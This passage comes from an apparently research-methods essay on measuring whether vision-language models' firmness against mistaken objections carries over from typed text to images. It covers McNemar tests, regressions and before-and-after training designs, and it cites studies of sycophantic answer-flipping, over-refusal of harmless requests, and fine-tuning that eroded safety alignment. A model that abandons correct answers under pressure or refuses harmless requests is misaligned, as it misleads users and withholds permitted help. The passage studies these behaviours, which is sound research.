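Many commercial models don't provide these probabilities. The most direct substitute is to ask each question many times in each mode and record how often the answer is right, but this is expensive. A cheaper option is Hayes and colleagues' small model, which takes the question, any images and the answer, and estimates the probability that the answer is right. On new questions, it separated right answers from wrong ones much better than the models' own stated confidence did (an AUROC of 0.863 against 0.610).

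It would need careful calibration before anyone used it to match difficulty. On four open models that weren't in its training data, its expected calibration error (ECE) was between 0.21 and 0.30, and adjusting it with about 100 graded answers brought this below 0.09. A study of matched pairs should make this adjustment separately for text and images. Otherwise, if it overestimated performance in one mode, pairs would look equally hard when they weren't.

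### Degrading the text

Spelling errors can change a model's behaviour without making the question harder. The model might respond as if the user were a child or typing in a hurry, and be more accommodating or correct them more often. The degraded arm would then no longer measure the effect of difficulty alone.

Unfamiliar text may also weaken a disposition in the same way as an image. *LLM Alignment--Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* (2026) tested models on typed inputs in an altered form that keeps their meaning. The share of sycophantic responses rose from 52.0% to 68.7% for Gemini 3 Flash, which learned the new form from examples in the prompt, and from 56.0% to 70.3% for GPT-4.1 mini, which learned it through fine-tuning. The paper concludes that the models kept much of their competence with the new form but less of their resistance to pressure.

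Part of that rise could be due to difficulty, since models that keep much of their competence may still lose some. But if the study's interpretation is right, a disposition can depend on *familiar* text instead of on text in general. Degraded text would then weaken it too, and comparing that text with screenshots would understate the text-bound effect. Using two unrelated methods to make the text harder is a sensible precaution, such as spelling errors in one version and clean but convoluted wording in another. If both give a flip rate near 18%, difficulty is the likelier cause. If they give 14% and 24%, at least one of them changes something besides difficulty.

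Equal average accuracy is also too weak a standard. A model could score 70% on 1,000 questions because it has a 70% chance of getting each one right, or because it always gets 700 right and always gets 300 wrong. Only in the first case could a right answer have been wrong on another attempt. Damage to the text could easily produce the second pattern by making some country names unrecognisable, while small blurred type produces something closer to the first. The researcher should therefore run each question several times and compare the full distribution of success rates across questions.

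### Using a regression

A regression can use all the questions instead of discarding those that don't match. For question *i*, model *m* and arm *k*, one version is

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{flip}_{imk}) = \alpha_i + \mu_m + \beta I_k + \gamma A_k + \delta h_{imk}$$

The logit is the logarithm of the odds. The term α allows some questions to flip more than others, and μ does the same for models. *I* is 1 if the words are in a picture, *A* is 1 if the message has any image attached, and *h* is the measured difficulty of that question for that model in that arm. The coefficient β estimates the effect of putting the words in a picture, holding constant the difficulty and whether an image is attached.

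The estimate depends on how accurately *h* is measured. If difficulty adds 8 points to the flip rate but a noisy measure captures only 5, β can absorb the other 3, which would then look like a change in disposition. The regression also extrapolates wherever the arms don't overlap in difficulty. If hardly any screenshots are as easy as the easiest typed questions, the result at that level of difficulty depends on the assumed form of the equation rather than on data.

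Each model should also have its own β, because opposite effects in different models could otherwise cancel out, as the effects of blank images on refusal did.

No method avoids all of these problems, but the methods tend to fail for different reasons. A 5-point remainder would be much more convincing if it appeared with all three methods (the degraded text, a comparison of answer probabilities and a regression) than if it appeared with only one.

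### Comparing the same questions

Every question appears in every arm, so researchers can compare its outcomes directly instead of treating the arms as separate groups. In the invented data, the model was right at first on 600 questions in both the rendered and the degraded arm. After the objection, it did the following:

| | Gives up the degraded-text answer | Keeps the degraded-text answer |
|---|---|---|
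| Gives up the screenshot answer | 50 | 90 |
| Keeps the screenshot answer | 40 | 420 |

McNemar's test uses only the 130 questions with different outcomes. If the form of the question made no difference to the flip rate, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, so the expected split would be 65 to 65. With *b* and *c* as the two actual counts, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c} = \frac{(90-40)^2}{90+40} \approx 19.2$$

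By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 5% of the time and reach 19.2 about once in 86,000 experiments. On these 600 questions, the flip rate is 23.3% with screenshots and 15.0% with degraded text, a difference of 8.3 points with a margin of error of about 3.7 points. Ignoring the pairing would widen that margin to 4.4 points.

The test shows that the flip rates differ on questions the model first got right in both arms, but not that those questions were equally hard, so the matching problem remains. It also assumes the questions are independent. A thousand questions made by swapping country names in five templates provide less evidence than a thousand independent questions would.

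Zhang, Feng and colleagues' study of blank images is a good model for the analysis. They used an exact version of McNemar's test, which also works when the counts are small, and for their main comparisons they published how many requests changed outcome in each direction, so readers can recalculate the results. In one comparison, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 33 harmless requests with a blank canvas but not with filler text of the same length, and one with the filler text but not the canvas. In another, they changed the word "file" to "image" in Gemini 2.5 Flash's instructions, and the counts were 12 and 13. These are nearly equal, but with so few requests the result rules out only effects larger than about 11 points. A study that finds that a gap disappears at equal difficulty should likewise report how large a gap it could have missed.

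They also ran 69 tests, so a few false alarms were likely, and two results were no longer significant after correction. They chose Qwen3-VL-8B because it showed the largest effect among five open models. An effect chosen for its size is often partly luck, so they measured it again in new runs. Anyone who tries five arms on a dozen models and writes about the most striking result should also repeat the measurement in new runs.

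### Measuring ordinary variation

Some of the 130 changes would have happened without any change of form. The researcher can find out how many by running the degraded arm twice. Suppose 44 questions flip only in the first run and 46 only in the second. The statistic is then (44 − 46)² / 90, or about 0.04, which is no sign of a difference between the runs, even though 90 questions changed their outcome. In the main comparison, the evidence that the screenshot had an effect is therefore the imbalance between 90 changes in one direction and 40 in the other. The total of 130 is not the number of questions the screenshot affected.

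Ordinary variation can also create a false imbalance if the arms run at different times, for example if the company updates its server in between. Zhang, Feng and colleagues found that their models' results varied even at temperature zero. Without an image, Qwen3-VL-8B refused 51%, 54% and 53% of borderline requests in three separate batches. The researchers therefore collected both sides of every comparison in the same batch. Running each arm five times in alternating order would be better still, because it would also give a flip rate for each question.

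### Why percentage points can mislead

Flip rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so the same change in a model's firmness shifts the rate by fewer percentage points when it starts near either limit. Adding 1 to the log-odds of a flip raises the rate from 5% to 13%, from 50% to 73%, or from 95% to 98%. A researcher who compared only percentage points would see a large effect in the second case and small ones in the others.

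Zhang, Li and colleagues found that refusals fell by about 26 percentage points when requests included a picture, both for LLaVA-NeXT-7B (from 30% to 4%) and for GPT-5.4 mini (from 83% to 57%). But the odds of refusal fell by a factor of about 10 for LLaVA-NeXT and less than 4 for GPT-5.4 mini. LLaVA-NeXT's refusal rate couldn't have fallen by more than 30 points, because it refused only 30% of typed requests.

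Users care about how many answers are wrong, so odds are not automatically the right measure either. It is best to report both measures and to be cautious about any conclusion that holds on only one of them.

### Before and after text-only training

The five arms can show that a finished model is less firm with pictures at equal difficulty, but not whether training on text caused the difference. For that, researchers have to train a model to resist mistaken objections using only typed conversations, and measure both modes before and after. With *F* as the flip rate, the difference-in-differences is

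$$D = (F_{T,\text{before}} - F_{T,\text{after}}) - (F_{I,\text{before}} - F_{I,\text{after}})$$

Suppose training lowers the flip rate from 30% to 10% with text, and from 40% to 32% with images. The improvements are 20 and 8 points, so *D* is 12 points, and two fifths of the benefit carries over to images. The odds of a flip fall by a factor of 3.9 with text and 1.4 with images, so transfer is incomplete on both scales.

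The gap that remains after training doesn't contain this information. All the rates in the table below are invented:

| What happened | Text, before → after | Images, before → after | Gap after training | *D* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transfer | 30% → 10% | 52% → 32% | 22 points | 0 |
| Partial transfer | 30% → 10% | 40% → 32% | 22 points | 12 |
| No transfer | 30% → 10% | 32% → 32% | 22 points | 20 |
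| No transfer, but no gap | 40% → 20% | 20% → 20% | 0 points | 20 |

The first three finished models are identical, with flip rates of 10% and 32%. In the first, the gap was there before training and the benefit carried over fully. In the third, the training did nothing for images. The last model has no gap at all, although nothing carried over. (Even "full transfer" depends on the scale here. In the first row, the odds fall by a factor of 3.9 with text but only 2.3 with images.)

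In Zhang, Li and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 82% of typed harmful requests and 50% of those with pictures. If it had refused none of either kind before its safety training, and that training had used only text, about three fifths of the benefit would have carried over to pictures. Measurements from before the training are needed to show whether transfer failed or partly succeeded, because a gap measured afterwards can easily suggest failure in either case.

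*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) reports that directions in a trained model's internal state that encode refusal of typed requests also work for images and video. This suggests that the modalities share some internal mechanisms, so training on text could also affect how a model responds to images and video, but it doesn't show how far the effects of a particular course of training carry over.

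### Running the training comparison

Mohsin and Fox (2026), in *Pressure, What Pressure?*, describe a training method that rewards a model separately for several things, including resisting pressure, staying faithful to the context it receives and being factually correct. The trained models also became better at resisting a form of pressure that was not included in training, by up to 17 points. This doesn't show that the improvement would carry over to images, but it makes the method a good candidate for testing whether it does.

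The method also rewards attention to evidence, so it may avoid training the model to resist all pushback. The test should still include valid corrections in both the text and image versions, because Pi and colleagues' models stopped accepting them after training.

The comparison should also include a copy of the model that gets the same amount of typed training without any objections. If that copy also improves, the cause is extra practice rather than training in firmness.

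Researchers need to measure difficulty again after training, because training may change it. Across 56 open models, De Marez and colleagues found that instruction tuning affected resistance to pressure mainly by strengthening the initial preference for the right answer, rather than by making the model less sensitive to pressure. If text-only training works the same way and strengthens that preference only on typed questions, the number of flips will fall more in text mode, even if the model's reaction to an objection hasn't changed in either mode. Measuring the initial preference and the reaction separately would reveal this. Running the degraded-text arm before and after training would also let researchers compare the improvement on screenshots with the improvement on equally hard text.

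*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) provides a useful template for the rest of the design. It gives the same 900 questions to an unmodified model and to versions trained by four different methods. It also asks each model to explain what is in every image, which there is no good reason to refuse, and tests general ability using the same questions and scoring for all of them. These checks distinguish a targeted improvement from general caution or a loss of skill.

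Adding firmness to a finished vision-language model doesn't quite match developers' usual practice, because in late fusion some of the text training comes before the image training. *What Transfers from Text to Vision?* (2026) describes an experiment that keeps this order. It gives the same image training to matching language models with and without instruction tuning, to see how instruction tuning affects their visual skills. Researchers could do the same with two language models that differ only in whether they have learned to resist pushback. If image training then erased the difference on both text and image questions, the problem would be forgetting rather than a failure to transfer.

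### The closest existing experiments

No published study seems to train honesty, calibration or resistance to pushback using only text and then test it on images. Yang and colleagues trained models on neutral questions about threatening images and tested the models' safety only on requests with images, so they have no text results to put in the formula. Lau and colleagues come closer by comparing training on typed and pictured material, but their study concerns mathematics.

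*Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (Gulati and Raval, 2026) did measure both modes, though the training made the model worse rather than better. Gulati and Raval fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on photographs of faces paired with racist answers, then tested it on unrelated questions. Another model scored how harmful the replies were from 0 to 100. The score rose from about 1 to 71 on questions with images, and to 41 on typed questions, apparently also from about 1. *D* is therefore about 30 points in favour of images, the modality used in training, and more than half of the harm carried over to text.

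The two sets of questions weren't matched. One had 150 general text prompts and the other had 250 questions about photographs, which may give a prejudiced model more opportunities to be offensive. So the result can't show how much of the difference is due to modality.

The number of weights available for training also mattered a great deal. Gulati and Raval added a limited number of adjustable weights to the model. With the fewest added weights, the score reached 39 on questions with images but stayed at about 1 on typed ones, so almost nothing had carried over. With 16 times as many, the scores were 71 and 41. The results of an experiment on firmness could depend just as much on the number of added weights, so it should test several values.
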